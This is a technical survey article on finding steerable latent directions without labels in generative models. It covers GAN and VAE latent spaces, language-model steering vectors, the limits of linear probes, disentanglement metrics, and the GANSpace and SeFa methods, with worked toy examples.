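# Unsupervised discovery of steerable latent directions in generative models

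## Latent codes, directions and the search without labels

A generative model is a program, fitted to a collection of examples, that produces new outputs resembling them, such as photographs of faces, molecules or paragraphs of text. Many of these models turn a list of numbers, called the latent code, into an output. A latent direction is a fixed vector that changes the output when added to the code, often in a way people can describe, such as making a face older or moving the camera closer. Unsupervised discovery means finding such directions without examples labelled for the property that changes. Researchers developed the idea on image generators, mostly between 2015 and 2020, and have since tried it on models built very differently. How well it transfers depends a good deal on how each model generates outputs and which of its internal vectors researchers can change.

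### How the models generate, and what can be moved

*How Generative Models Generate* (Chen, 2026) groups generative models by how they turn randomness into output. Some transform a random input directly, some build the output piece by piece, and some start with a rough state and update it many times.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) draws a latent code z from a simple distribution, usually a bell curve in every coordinate, and passes it once through a network called the generator to produce the output x = G(z). A second network, the discriminator, is used only during training. It is trained to distinguish generated outputs from real ones, and its results are used to improve the generator. Steering methods change the output by moving z. In StyleGAN, a family of generators that much of this research uses, they can instead move a second vector, w, which a small network computes from z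 and which controls every layer of the generator.

A variational autoencoder (VAE) consists of an encoder, which maps an example to a narrow probability distribution over latent codes, and a decoder, which maps codes back to examples. Training rewards faithful reconstruction and penalizes distributions that are far from a fixed prior, so that codes drawn from the prior also decode to plausible examples. Here too, z is the vector to move, and the encoder provides a code for real photographs as well as generated ones.

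Every layer of a normalizing flow is invertible. The model generates an example by computing x = f(z) and recovers its latent code by computing z = f⁻¹(x), so each real example has an exact code. A GAN has no such inverse, so finding a code for a given image requires searching for one that roughly reproduces it.

Diffusion models begin with pure noise, and a network repeatedly predicts what noise to remove until an image is left. It is much less clear where the latent code is in such a model. Schaerf (2025), in *The Evolving Nature of Latent Spaces*, examined the candidates, none of which determines the whole image the way the code of a GAN or VAE does. The starting noise affects mainly composition, and a modest change to it can produce a quite different picture. The numerical form of the text prompt has a strong influence, but a point midway between the prompts for a dog and an astronomer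 riding a horse produced the interior of a room. Many diffusion models work on a compressed grid that a VAE decodes at the end, and Schaerf likens that grid to a compressed image file. The narrow middle layer of the denoising network, known as h-space, comes closest to the old idea of a latent space, but some information bypasses it through side connections, and its contents change at every denoising step. *LatentGandr* (2026) also describes diffusion models as lacking the clear semantic axes of GANs. These differences matter for the whole subject because image generation moved toward diffusion from about 2020, just as label-free search on GANs was starting.

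A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on everything before it. No single code stands for the whole text. In *The Latent Space*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) define the latent space of such a model as the family of its hidden states, the internal vectors that each layer produces. In a transformer, the usual architecture, each token position has one running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. The model turns the last version of this vector into probabilities for the next token. One can move the vector at a chosen layer. Yu and colleagues also point out that training by reconstruction gives the latent spaces of image models a fairly smooth geometry, while next-token prediction puts no explicit constraint on geometry. There is therefore less reason in advance to expect a straight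 line through a language model's activations to have a single meaning.

### The edit, and a toy generator

The edit is the same in nearly all of this work:

z′ = z + αd

Here z is the latent code, d is the latent direction and α is the step size, a signed number. Setting α = 0 leaves the code unchanged, a larger α moves it further along d, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. The generator then turns the new code z′ into an output as it would any other code. In a language model, the residual stream takes the place of z, and d is called a steering vector. The formula is easy to compute, but using it relies on the strong assumption that one fixed d has the same effect from every starting point.

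A toy generator makes the geometry visible. Suppose that a model draws blobs from two latent coordinates, and that each blob has two factors of variation:

size = 2z₁ + z₂

roundness = z₂

The space is entangled because the second coordinate affects both factors. Raising z₂ alone, by moving along (0, 1), adds α to both roundness and size. Moving along (1, 0) changes only the size, which grows by 2α. To change only the roundness, the move must also lower z₁ enough to offset the effect of z₂ on size. Along (−0.5, 1), the size changes by 2 × (−0.5α) + α = 0, and the roundness changes by α.

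These two clean directions are not perpendicular. Their inner product (multiply matching coordinates and add) is 1 × (−0.5) + 0 × 1 = −0.5, whereas perpendicular vectors give zero. A direction that leaves a factor unchanged must be perpendicular to the direction in which that factor rises fastest, which is (2, 1) for size and (0, 1) for roundness. So (1, 0) is perpendicular to (0, 1), and (−0.5, 1) is perpendicular to (2, 1), but the two edits need not be perpendicular to each other. A search method that returns only perpendicular directions cannot return both, however much data it has.

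### From vector arithmetic to label-free search

In *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks*, Radford, Metz and Chintala (2015) applied the arithmetic used on word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen", to the latent codes of generated faces. The results were unstable with one face per concept but consistent when they averaged the codes of three, presumably because averaging cancels much of what the faces do not share. They also found that face pose varies along a line. The generator was trained without labels, but a person had to pick the faces for each concept, which is a small amount of labelling.

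Later work replaced the person with a classifier. In *Interpreting the Latent Space of GANs for Semantic Face Editing*, Shen, Gu and colleagues (2019) generated 500,000 faces and scored each for age, gender, smile, eyeglasses and pose with a network trained on human-annotated photographs. For each attribute, they kept the 10,000 highest-scoring and 10,000 lowest-scoring faces and fitted a flat boundary between the latent codes of the two groups. They used the vector perpendicular to that boundary as the attribute's direction. The boundaries correctly classified over 95 percent of clear-cut held-out faces and 75 to 90 percent of all faces, including ambiguous ones.

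Labels did not remove entanglement. Edits toward old age tended to make faces male as well, and adding eyeglasses changed age and gender. Applied to the toy generator, the method would find (2, 1) for size, and a step along that direction also changes roundness. Shen and colleagues proposed subtracting from the first direction its component along the second, which gives n₁ − (n₁ᵀn₂)n₂ when both vectors are scaled to length one. On the toy generator this gives exactly the clean directions, up to length, with (1, 0) for size and, with the roles swapped, (−0.5, 1) for roundness. The cosine between the toy's two uncorrected directions is 0.45 (zero would mean perpendicular), close to the 0.49 that Shen and colleagues measured between age and gender. They attributed such overlaps partly to the training photographs, in which older men wear glasses more often. In StyleGAN's w space, however, edits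 along the age direction also added eyeglasses even though the two directions were almost perpendicular, so the subtraction could change very little.

A scoring model can also replace labels for vaguer properties. *GANalyze* (Goetschalckx, Andonian and colleagues, 2019) used a network that predicts how memorable a photograph is, and optimized a direction so that a step of α would raise the predicted score by α. In the paper's memory game, people had to spot repeated images, and they recognized a larger share of the repeats with every increase in α.

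Another line of work replaced attribute labels and scorers with edits that software can make automatically, such as zooming, shifting or recoloring a picture. Jahanian, Chai and Isola (2019), in *On the "steerability" of generative adversarial networks*, generated an image, applied such an edit to it, and looked for the direction d that makes G(z + αd) match the edited image as closely as possible, averaged over many codes z and step sizes α. Their title gave the field the word "steerable", which they borrowed from a class of image filters. The directions worked only within limits, which they traced to the training photographs. For example, a direction that turned red sports cars blue could not recolor fire trucks.

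Plumerault, Le Borgne and Hudelot (2020), in *Controlling generative models with continuous factors of variations*, started from the observation that shifting an image is easier than locating the object in it. They moved the image in small steps, searched at each step for a latent code that reproduced the result, and fitted a single axis to these codes. Their method suits what they call continuous factors, such as position and scale, rather than modal ones, such as object category, which form separate clusters.

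Fully label-free search arrived in 2020 with two methods. In *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in the GAN Latent Space*, Voynov and Babenko (2020) trained a set of directions so that a second network could tell their effects apart. In *GANSpace*, Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020) took the directions in which a generator's internal vectors vary most. Each group presented its work as the first of its kind, but in 2018 Ramesh, Choi and LeCun had traced curves through the latent space of a trained GAN without labels. Voynov and Babenko discuss this earlier work and write that its curves required a lot of new computation for each starting code and usually changed several factors at once.

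Researchers disagree about what counts as supervision. Voynov and Babenko call the zoom-and-shift methods self-supervised, while Vali and Bäckström (2024), in *Unsupervised Panoptic Interpretation of Latent Spaces in GANs Using Space-Filling Vector Quantization*, classify them as supervised. The more useful test is whether someone has to specify the factor before the search starts. Vali and Bäckström's classification fits that test better, since these methods require choosing a factor such as zoom in advance.

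### Why search without labels

The simpler reason to search without labels is that, as Härkönen and colleagues objected, labelled methods need expensive manual supervision for every new control. Shen and colleagues could easily add an attribute only if a detector for it existed, and GANalyze depended on a memorability predictor that others had built. For many properties, no such model exists. Image programs can easily produce some edits, but no simple program can make a face smile.

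The second reason is that a labelled search finds only what the searcher thought to look for. This matters more than the first, because a bigger budget would not fix it. In BigGAN, a large GAN trained on a thousand categories of photographs, Voynov and Babenko's method found a direction nobody had asked for, which fades out the background and leaves the main object on white. The same objection applies to newer methods for text-to-image diffusion models that compare two prompts differing in one attribute. *ELROND* (2026) points out that whoever writes the prompts must already know the attribute, so these methods can't find unknown variations. Steering vectors for language models often come from similar pairs. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) subtracts the activations for a prompt such as "hate" from those for "love", so whoever chooses the two words decides in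 advance what the direction is for.

A labelled search can still reveal unexpected things about what a concept consists of. Goetschalckx and colleagues searched for a direction that made images more memorable and found that it enlarged the object, centered it, made it rounder where that was realistic, and removed clutter, none of which they had specified. But a labelled search cannot find a concept that nobody has named.

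A search without labels may never find the factor the user wants, whereas labels let the user target it. Härkönen and colleagues found their face edits remarkably close to labelled ones, though they tended to be slightly more entangled; in one case, hair and a microphone disappeared along with the intended change. A label-free search is also limited to the variation the generator produces. In their car generator, making a car sportier also put it on an open road, which probably reflects how advertisers photograph sports cars.

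Another way to avoid labels is to train a new generator in which each coordinate controls one factor. InfoGAN and β-VAE are well-known attempts. Voynov and Babenko judged that such models often produce lower-quality and less varied output, and Härkönen and colleagues noted that almost no researchers had the resources to train a general model on the scale of BigGAN. Searching an already trained generator does not change the quality of its output.

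### Discovery, naming and use

"Unsupervised" refers only to the discovery step, which produces a list of vectors without using labels. This step still involves human choices, such as which internal vector to search and, in many methods, how many directions to find. The resulting vectors have no names and their signs are arbitrary, so a vector that controls age may point toward either "older" or "younger".

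People usually name the directions, attaching a description to each vector. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface with a slider for each direction, in which a user watches the image change and types in a name; they call this an optional, one-time labelling effort. Voynov and Babenko had eleven assessors judge whether each direction acted consistently across starting codes and changed a single, easily interpreted factor. Vali and Bäckström regard this step as the weak point of label-free methods because the user must inspect every direction to learn which are useful, and the method of Härkönen and colleagues produces as many directions as there are latent dimensions, which is 512 for StyleGAN2. Inspection time therefore offsets some of the reduction in labelling work, although a person looks at each direction once instead of collecting thousands of labelled examples for each attribute.

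A model can also name the directions. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) describes a system that samples 30 continuations from a language model, extracts the two main axes along which their activations differ, and has a second language model label each axis. No person takes part, but the labels depend on what the second model learned from human writing, so the naming is arguably not unsupervised in the same sense as the discovery.

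To make an edit, a user picks a direction d and a step size α, then adds αd to a new code. This requires no further labels, but a wrong or incomplete name for the direction carries over into every edit. For example, if a direction named "age" also adds eyeglasses, a user who moves the "age" slider will get eyeglasses too.

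## What makes a direction steerable

Moving along a steerable direction changes one factor of variation gradually and in the same way from many starting codes, while the output stays well formed. Researchers test these properties separately because a direction can have some without the others. For example, a direction that recolors cars cleanly may have no effect on birds.

### The properties and their tests

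Almost any vector changes the output if it is long enough, so the basic test of a direction is to compare it with a random one of equal length. When Voynov and Babenko let their directions grow freely during training, some became so long that nearly every starting code led to the same image, and they had to fix the length. In language models, the difference between chosen and random directions can be fairly small. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how strongly small steps along a direction change the probabilities of the next tokens. One common way to get a direction for a concept is to average the activations on texts that express it and subtract the average on neutral texts. The output was 90 percent more sensitive to such directions than to random ones.

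Adding a direction may change a model's output substantially without having the intended effect. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) tests for this on yes-or-no questions by adding a direction for "yes" or "no" while the model reasons, then comparing its effect with that of random perpendicular directions. If answers flipped only because the activations had become unnatural, the random directions should flip them about as often.

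A direction should also have the same effect on different starting codes. Voynov and Babenko's assessors saw each direction applied to ten random codes. For language models, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) counts the "anti-steerable" samples, on which steering moves the model away from the intended behavior. A positive average effect can hide many such samples. In image models, a direction's effect often differs between categories. A redness direction that Jahanian and colleagues found in BigGAN recolored jellyfish but left goldfinches yellow.

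Consistency is harder to get in language models. Shafran and Geva calculated, separately for each context, the direction that would most promote words related to a concept. In most of their four models, the best directions for the same concept had a cosine similarity below 0.2 across contexts. A direction taken from another context was at most 40 percent as well aligned with the concept as the context's own best direction. A fixed direction could still work moderately well in every context, but given these results, it is unlikely to work equally well in all of them.

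An edit should leave other factors unchanged, and checking this requires measuring those factors too. In the toy generator, someone who moved along (0, 1) and measured only roundness would miss the change in size. In BigGAN, a brightness direction turned an erupting volcano into a dormant one. Such checks cover only the factors someone thought to measure, which is one reason people still look at the images.

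The response should grow with the step size, without jumps or reversals. To check this, one applies several step sizes to the same code and measures the factor at each. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* plots the average effect at seven multipliers between −1.5 and 1.5, although a smooth average can hide jumps or reversals on individual prompts. For molecules, *Unsupervised Discovery of Steerable Factors When Graph Deep Generative Models Are Entangled* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) scores whether each sequence of edited molecules changes monotonically.

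Every direction stops working at some step size. Jahanian and colleagues found that zooming in on a Persian cat eventually stopped enlarging the cat, while other edits made the picture unrealistic. Image quality worsened once vertical shifts exceeded about 150 pixels or zooms exceeded about 8×. A test of a direction's range therefore needs to measure both the property being edited and image quality at each step size.

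In language models, quality usually means fluency. Shafran and Geva found that while the text stayed fluent, about 94.5 percent of the probability that steering added went to tokens already among the most likely 2.5 percent. In Llama and Mistral, steering moved substantial probability to unlikely tokens only at strengths that had already damaged fluency, and in the other two models it largely failed to do so even then. Steering that keeps text fluent therefore mostly shifts probability among continuations that were already plausible.

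A search usually returns many directions, and some of them may have the same effect. Detecting these duplicates requires comparing outputs, as Voynov and Babenko's second network does, because the angle between two directions does not show whether their effects differ. Suppose the toy generator had a third coordinate that did not affect its output. Then (1, 0, 5) and (1, 0, −5) would point in nearly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.92, yet both would enlarge the blob by the same amount and change nothing else.

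### How training data limits the range

Jahanian and colleagues tested how closely the range of an edit follows the variety of the training photographs. For 100 of BigGAN's categories, they measured how much brightness, object position and object size vary among the photographs. They then moved 200 generated images per category a large step forward and a large step back along each edit's direction, and measured the gap between the two averages. Categories with more varied photographs tended to have larger gaps, with correlations of 0.59 for brightness, 0.39 for vertical position, 0.37 for zoom and 0.28 for horizontal position. Zooming changed the size of laptops much more than that of robins, whose size varies little in the photographs.

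These correlations are modest. Their squares imply that variety in the data accounts for 8 to 35 percent of the differences between categories. Curved paths through the latent space showed the same pattern, with correlations of 0.49 to 0.60, so the limit does not come from using straight paths.

Changing the training data gives more direct evidence. Jahanian and colleagues trained a small GAN on handwritten digits, with and without edited copies of the digits in the training set. With the copies, steering came closer to the intended edits, and the digits kept their shape at larger steps. Training the generator and the direction together helped further. On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, none of these approaches produced realistic edits. The limit is not absolute, since StyleGAN could turn faces an unnatural green while leaving the rest of the picture unchanged.

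A generator may be able to produce an output that a user cannot steer it to. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025) separates a model's ability to produce an output from a user's ability to steer to it, and reports a user study in which text-to-image models were consistently hard to steer. Users in the study steered with text and images, but the same distinction applies to latent directions.

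### Why a readable property may not move

Researchers often get a direction by fitting a linear probe, a weighted sum of an activation's coordinates that predicts a property, such as the birth year of the person a text mentions. The weights form a candidate steering vector. A successful probe shows only that the activation contains the information, and steering also requires later layers to use it. For example, if a model stores the year in two coordinates and later layers use only the second, changing the first does not affect the output, even though a probe on it predicts the year perfectly.

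*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence in models that control robots. A property is weakly decodable if a probe predicts it on new examples of the same kind. It is strongly decodable if the same probe still works after a deliberate change to the input, which exposes many accidental correlations. It is steerable if shifting the activation makes the model act as it would on the changed input.

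A probe can miss a usable direction even when one exists. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, trace this to the way a probe sets its weights. Along each principal component (one of the uncorrelated axes that together describe how the activations vary), the weight is

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between the activation's coordinate on that axis and the property, σ² is the variance along the axis, n is the number of examples, and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares sets λ to zero. Take an axis with variance 4 and covariance 1, and a much quieter one with variance 0.0001 and covariance 0.001. Without a penalty, their weights are 0.25 and 10, so the quiet axis dominates the probe. With λ/n = 1, the weights become 0.2 and about 0.001. Sampling noise alone can produce a small covariance on an axis that the model never uses.

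Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with 8,000 prompts about people's birth years. In one person's activation, they replaced the component along the probe's direction with the value from another person's, then checked whether the predicted decade moved toward the second person's. With the least-squares probe, the error was 13.7, the same as with no intervention. A penalized probe, with λ chosen for the best intervention result, reduced the error to 7.1, and a direction trained on intervention results reduced it to 6.4, so even these two directions gave only partial control.

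In Llama, testing on held-out data would have raised suspicion about the least-squares probe, because it predicted worse than the penalized one. The same test would not have helped in a small transformer trained on sequences from a three-state process. The least-squares probe predicted held-out data about ten times better than the penalized probe there, but steering with it had almost no effect.

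High variance doesn't guarantee control either. In Llama, the highest-variance axis of the activations had about 6,700 times the variance of the penalized probe's direction, which put little weight on that axis. Unsupervised methods that rank directions by variance may therefore rank some highly that give little control.

Shafran and Geva explain why the effect of a direction depends on the context. For a small step v, the change in the total probability of words related to a concept is approximately

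σ(Jv) × σ(r) × corr(r, Jv)

Here J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each token's score changes for a very small change in each coordinate of the activation. The vector r has a 1 for every related token and a 0 for every other. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The three factors are:

- **Capacity**, σ(Jv), is how much the step changes the scores at all.
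- **Responsiveness**, σ(r), equals √(q(1 − q)), where q is the current probability of the related words. It is 0.5 when q is one half and only 0.01 when q is one in ten thousand.
- **Alignment**, corr(r, Jv), is positive if the step favors the related words and negative if it suppresses them.

Shafran and Geva checked the formula on 16,000 passages and 50 concepts, comparing cases in the top and bottom quarters of each factor. Low capacity cut the effect by 84 percent, low responsiveness cut it by 95 percent, and low alignment could reverse it. Restricting probes to high-capacity directions improved median steering scores by 17 to 118 percent, depending on the model. Accuracy at detecting the concept fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 percent, which suggests that much of the ordinary probes' directions was useless for steering.

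A readable direction sometimes controls the output. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) reports a test on three video diffusion models with starting noise that made an object roll left. Adding the direction that a probe associated with rightward motion reversed the roll far more often than adding the leftward direction as a control. It also worked more often than prompting for rightward motion, which succeeded in 30 percent of cases for one model and in 4 percent or fewer for the other two. In a language model, *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found that removing a probe's direction changed the model's behavior on 18.1 percent of statements, compared with 0.7 percent for removing randomly chosen features. Readability is therefore a reasonable way to find candidate directions, provided that someone then intervenes on them and measures the result.

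### What the distribution of codes cannot reveal

These tests apply to a direction that someone has already found. The best-known theoretical result on finding one without labels concerns disentangled representations, in which each coordinate corresponds to a single factor of variation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can learn such representations from unlabelled data for arbitrary generative models. A method needs assumptions about both the model and the data.

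GANs usually draw their codes from an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution that is equally wide in every direction. The density at a code z is proportional to exp(−‖z‖²/2), where ‖z‖ is the distance from the origin. Rotating all the codes leaves these distances unchanged, so the rotated codes have the same distribution as the originals.

Now take a clean generator G, in which z₁ sets the size of a blob and z₂ sets its roundness. Rotate its codes by 45 degrees:

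u₁ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

u₂ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2

A second generator, H, takes u as its code, undoes the rotation and then applies G. Raising u₁ alone by α makes the blob larger by α/√2 and less round by the same amount, so H is entangled. G and H produce the same images with the same probabilities, from codes with the same distribution, so no one can tell from the images alone which generator made them. A method that recovers the coordinates of G will therefore be wrong if the true generator was H.

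The theorem also covers distributions that change under rotation, as long as their coordinates are independent. Transforming each coordinate to follow a bell curve, rotating, and then reversing the transformation mixes the coordinates without changing their distribution.

Without labels, a search needs another source of information to choose one direction over another. This may be the generator itself, which can respond much more strongly along some directions than others. It may also be data with extra structure, such as video in which the object stays the same while its position changes. Or the method may have a built-in bias, for example toward perpendicular directions or effects that are easy to tell apart.

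Locatello and colleagues stress that their theorem rules out success for arbitrary models, and that real models may have structure that a suitable bias can exploit. The theorem also doesn't imply that an entangled generator lacks steerable directions. In H, moving along (1/√2, 1/√2) changes only the size, just as moving along (1, 0) does in G. A search on a trained generator can also change a code and observe the resulting image, which provides more information than a collection of images does. But if size and roundness changed the image equally strongly and in unrelated ways, a method that looked only for strong effects would have no basis for preferring either of them to a mixture.

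The accompanying experiments gave little evidence that the available methods had the right biases. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) trained over 14,000 VAEs with six methods on eight data sets for *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, an extended version of the study. The choice of method explained 37 percent of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 percent, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to identify the good models without labels. The models were small, with ten latent coordinates, so the percentages may not apply to large generators.

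### Six scores and why they disagree

The scores in these experiments use labels, because they compare the coordinates of a code with known factors. Several rely on entropy, which measures how uncertain a quantity is, and on mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. All six scores run from 0 to 1, and higher values mean the code is more disentangled.

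| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| BetaVAE | Accuracy of a linear classifier that guesses which factor the examples in each pair share, from the average absolute difference between their codes in each coordinate |
| FactorVAE | Accuracy of a majority vote that guesses which factor a batch of examples shares, from the coordinate that varies least in the batch relative to its usual variation |
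| MIG (mutual information gap) | For each factor, its mutual information with the most informative coordinate minus that with the runner-up, divided by the factor's entropy; averaged over factors |
| DCI disentanglement | For each coordinate, how far its usefulness for prediction is concentrated on one factor; averaged with more weight on more useful coordinates |
| Modularity | For each coordinate, how small its mutual information with other factors is compared with that for its main factor; averaged over coordinates |
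| SAP (separated attribute predictability) | For each factor, how much better the best single coordinate predicts it than the runner-up does; averaged over factors |

The metrics disagree partly because MIG and SAP measure whether each factor sits in a single coordinate, while DCI disentanglement and Modularity measure whether each coordinate holds a single factor. In *How to Not Measure Disentanglement*, Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke (2019) give the example of rectangles with length x and width y, encoded as (x, x², y, y³). Every coordinate depends on one factor, as DCI disentanglement and Modularity require. But x and x² are equally informative about the length, and y and y³ about the width, so the MIG is zero. Locatello and colleagues found that the metrics conflicted in a similar way on two trained models that looked about equally disentangled. One had a MIG of 0.66 and a DCI score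 of 0.77, while the other had 0.33 and 0.94.

The calculations also have weaknesses. Sepliarskaia and colleagues constructed a code in which every coordinate mixes all three factors in nearly equal parts. It received a perfect FactorVAE score because that score only requires a different coordinate to vary least when each factor is held fixed. DCI weights coordinates by importance, so a clean coordinate can hide a mixed one. In another of their examples, one coordinate is perfectly clean and holds 91 percent of the total importance, while the other is mixed, predicts little, and scores 0.53. The weighted average is 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.53, or about 0.96, although the code barely captures the second factor. SAP commonly uses linear predictors, so it can penalize a clean code whose relation to the factors is strongly curved. *Measuring Disentanglement* (2020), a review of such scores, also warns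 that a code can be highly modular even when the factors are very hard to recover from it.

A high value on one score is therefore weak evidence, and agreement among several is stronger evidence. Liu and colleagues applied all six scores to models that generate molecules and three-dimensional shapes. Most values were low, though DCI was an exception, so they judged the latent spaces entangled.

However, low scores do not rule out steering, because all six metrics assess the coordinate axes, and a steerable direction need not lie along one. *Enriching Disentanglement* (2023) tested a synthetic code that was a rotation of the true factors. The code scored 0.96 on BetaVAE, 0.40 on DCI disentanglement, 0.34 on FactorVAE and 0.17 on MIG. As with the generator H, each factor in such a code still has a fixed direction that changes it alone.

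## Directions from variance and from the generator's weights

Two of the simplest label-free methods look for directions inside the generator. GANSpace, by Härkönen and colleagues, ranks directions by how much the generator's internal vectors vary along them. SeFa, short for Semantic Factorization, ranks them by how strongly the generator's first layer of weights stretches them. Both use standard linear algebra, so we can work out exactly which directions they rank highest.

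### Principal components of the generator's vectors

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a cloud of points is most spread out, then the most spread-out direction perpendicular to that one, and so on. If C is the covariance matrix of the points, their variance along a unit vector d is

dᵀCd

The principal components are the eigenvectors of C, meaning the vectors that C rescales without turning, ranked by this variance.

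Running PCA on a GAN's input codes z would not single out any direction, because the codes vary equally in all of them. Their covariance matrix C is the identity, so dᵀCd = dᵀd = 1 for every unit vector d. PCA on a finite sample would still return a ranked list, but the ranking would reflect only sampling noise. Pixels do vary unequally, but their distribution is too complex to analyze easily, so Härkönen and colleagues applied PCA to vectors from the early part of the generator.

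StyleGAN is the easy case. An eight-layer network M turns z into w, and the values of w are spread unevenly. Härkönen and colleagues drew a million codes, computed w = M(z) for each, and ran PCA on the results. With the components as the columns of a matrix V, the edit is

w′ = w + Vx

where x has one entry per component, and each entry stays at zero until a user moves its slider. The later layers read w directly, so there is no need to go back to z.

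BigGAN has no w, so the procedure needs an extra step to return to the input:

1. Draw random codes z, with the image category held fixed, and record the features y that the first linear layer computes from each.
2. Run PCA on the features to get the components v₁, v₂ and so on, and the mean μ.
3. Draw a new set of codes and compute each one's coordinate along component k, which is x = vₖᵀ(y − μ).
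4. Find the latent direction uₖ for which uₖx is closest to z, measured by the total squared distance over all codes.

The last step is a linear regression with the solution uₖ = Σxz / Σx², which weights each code z by its coordinate x on the component. The direction uₖ points from codes with low coordinates toward codes with high ones. Directions computed for huskies also worked on other categories, and one of them controlled zoom in every category tested. Later components were less consistent. A direction that made pictures bluer could produce a winter scene in one category and a night scene in another.

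An experiment on generated cats shows that the top-ranked components control different features from the rest. When Härkönen and colleagues fixed the coordinates of the first eight of the 512 components and randomized the others, the cat's pose and the camera angle stayed roughly constant while its appearance varied. Randomizing only the first eight did the reverse. Eight randomly chosen directions did not separate pose and camera angle from appearance in this way. In all the models they explored, large changes in layout and viewpoint came only from about the first 20 components. In the face model, the first 100 components accounted for 85 percent of the variance, and the other 412 made only small adjustments to shape and tone.

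### Applying a component at chosen layers

Many of these components still mix factors. In the face model, component v₁ (the second, counting from zero) turns the head but also changes the person's apparent gender. StyleGAN feeds w into every layer, but each layer can receive a different vector. Härkönen and colleagues added v₁ to the w of layers 0 to 2 only. The head still turned, while gender expression and identity changed much less. Another component, v₄, mixed lighting with age and hairstyle, and applying it only from layer 5 onward changed the lighting more cleanly.

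This works because early layers mostly determine the layout of the picture and later ones its colors and textures. BigGAN also feeds its code into intermediate layers, so the same trick is possible there. However, Härkönen and colleagues judged the results more entangled, because BigGAN's training never gave different layers different codes. The trick cannot separate two factors that the same layers control. It also makes the search longer, because a face generator with 18 layers has 171 ranges of consecutive layers for each component, and a person has to try them to find the good ones.

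Narrowing the analysis itself can have a similar effect. *Latent-Identity Tuning in Text-to-Image Personalization Models* ran PCA on the several tokens (vectors) that represent a person's identity in a text-to-image system.

In this 2026 paper, components computed from all the tokens together produced smooth overall changes, such as to apparent age, but often altered several parts of the face at once. Components computed from one token at a time made more local changes, and one of them controlled eye color.

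### SeFa: directions from the weights alone

Shen and Zhou (2021), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, showed that candidate directions can come from the weights without any sampling. In most GANs, the first step applied to the latent code is a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

y = Az + b

Moving the code by αn changes the result to

A(z + αn) + b = y + αAn

The change, αAn, does not depend on z, so at this stage the edit is the same for every starting code. If An is zero, the edit has no effect at all. Shen and Zhou therefore look for the direction that makes An as long as possible:

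maximize ‖An‖² = nᵀAᵀAn, subject to nᵀn = 1

Without the constraint, one could make An longer simply by making n longer. A Lagrange multiplier λ builds the constraint into the quantity to maximize, which becomes nᵀAᵀAn − λ(nᵀn − 1). Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

AᵀAn = λn

So n must be an eigenvector of AᵀA. Multiplying both sides by nᵀ shows that ‖An‖² = λ, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is the best direction. The eigenvectors of AᵀA are also the right singular vectors of A.

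For k directions, Shen and Zhou maximize the sum of the k squared lengths, again requiring only that each vector have length one. This sum is largest when all k vectors equal the top eigenvector, so to keep the directions distinct, they take the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. These eigenvectors are perpendicular to one another because AᵀA is symmetric, but the goal of a large effect does not itself require perpendicular directions.

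The toy generator shows what the objective rewards. Treat its two formulas, size = 2z₁ + z₂ and roundness = z₂, as the first layer. Then A has the rows (2, 1) and (0, 1), and AᵀA has the rows (4, 2) and (2, 2). Its eigenvalues are about 5.24 and 0.76, with these directions:

| Direction | Change in size per unit step | Change in roundness per unit step |
|---|---|---|
| (0.85, 0.53) | 2.23 | 0.53 |
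| (0.53, −0.85) | 0.20 | −0.85 |

Neither direction changes only one factor. The direction (1, 0), which changes only size, has a squared effect of 4, compared with 5.24 for a mixed direction. When one step can change two factors, both changes count toward the objective, so a mixed direction can score higher than a pure one.

In StyleGAN, A is the matrix that turns w into a layer's style code, the numbers that adjust each channel of that layer. Shen and Zhou stack the matrices of the layers they want to study and decompose the result, so the directions they find depend on the layers they choose. For cars, the early layers gave directions for rotation, the middle layers for shape and the late layers for color. Ten annotators looked at the top 50 directions at each level in five models and counted how many made an obvious change and how many had a meaning. In the early layers both counts were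 between 9 and 15, so most of the 50 directions did little. In the late layers both counts were higher but often further apart. For street scenes, 36 directions made an obvious change and 15 had a meaning.

### What each method assumes and costs

GANSpace assumes that important factors make the internal vectors vary a lot, while SeFa assumes that they correspond to large changes after the first transformation. On StyleGAN these assumptions can lead to opposite rankings, because GANSpace leaves out what the generator does with w and SeFa leaves out which values of w occur. Suppose one coordinate of w has a standard deviation of 3 and the next layer multiplies it by 0.1, while another has a standard deviation of 0.05 and the layer multiplies it by 2. GANSpace ranks the first coordinate higher, because its variance is 9 against 0.0025. SeFa ranks the second higher, because a unit step along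 it has a squared effect of 4 against 0.01, even though that step is 20 standard deviations, far beyond the values that normally occur.

GANSpace and SeFa are much closer on BigGAN. *OptGAN* (2022) argues mathematically that SeFa approximately finds principal components. For a purely linear layer, the features y have covariance AAᵀ because the codes z have identity covariance. The eigenvectors of AAᵀ are the left singular vectors of A, and the regression back to z gives the matching right singular vectors, each divided by its singular value. With enough samples, GANSpace should therefore recover SeFa's directions, up to length.

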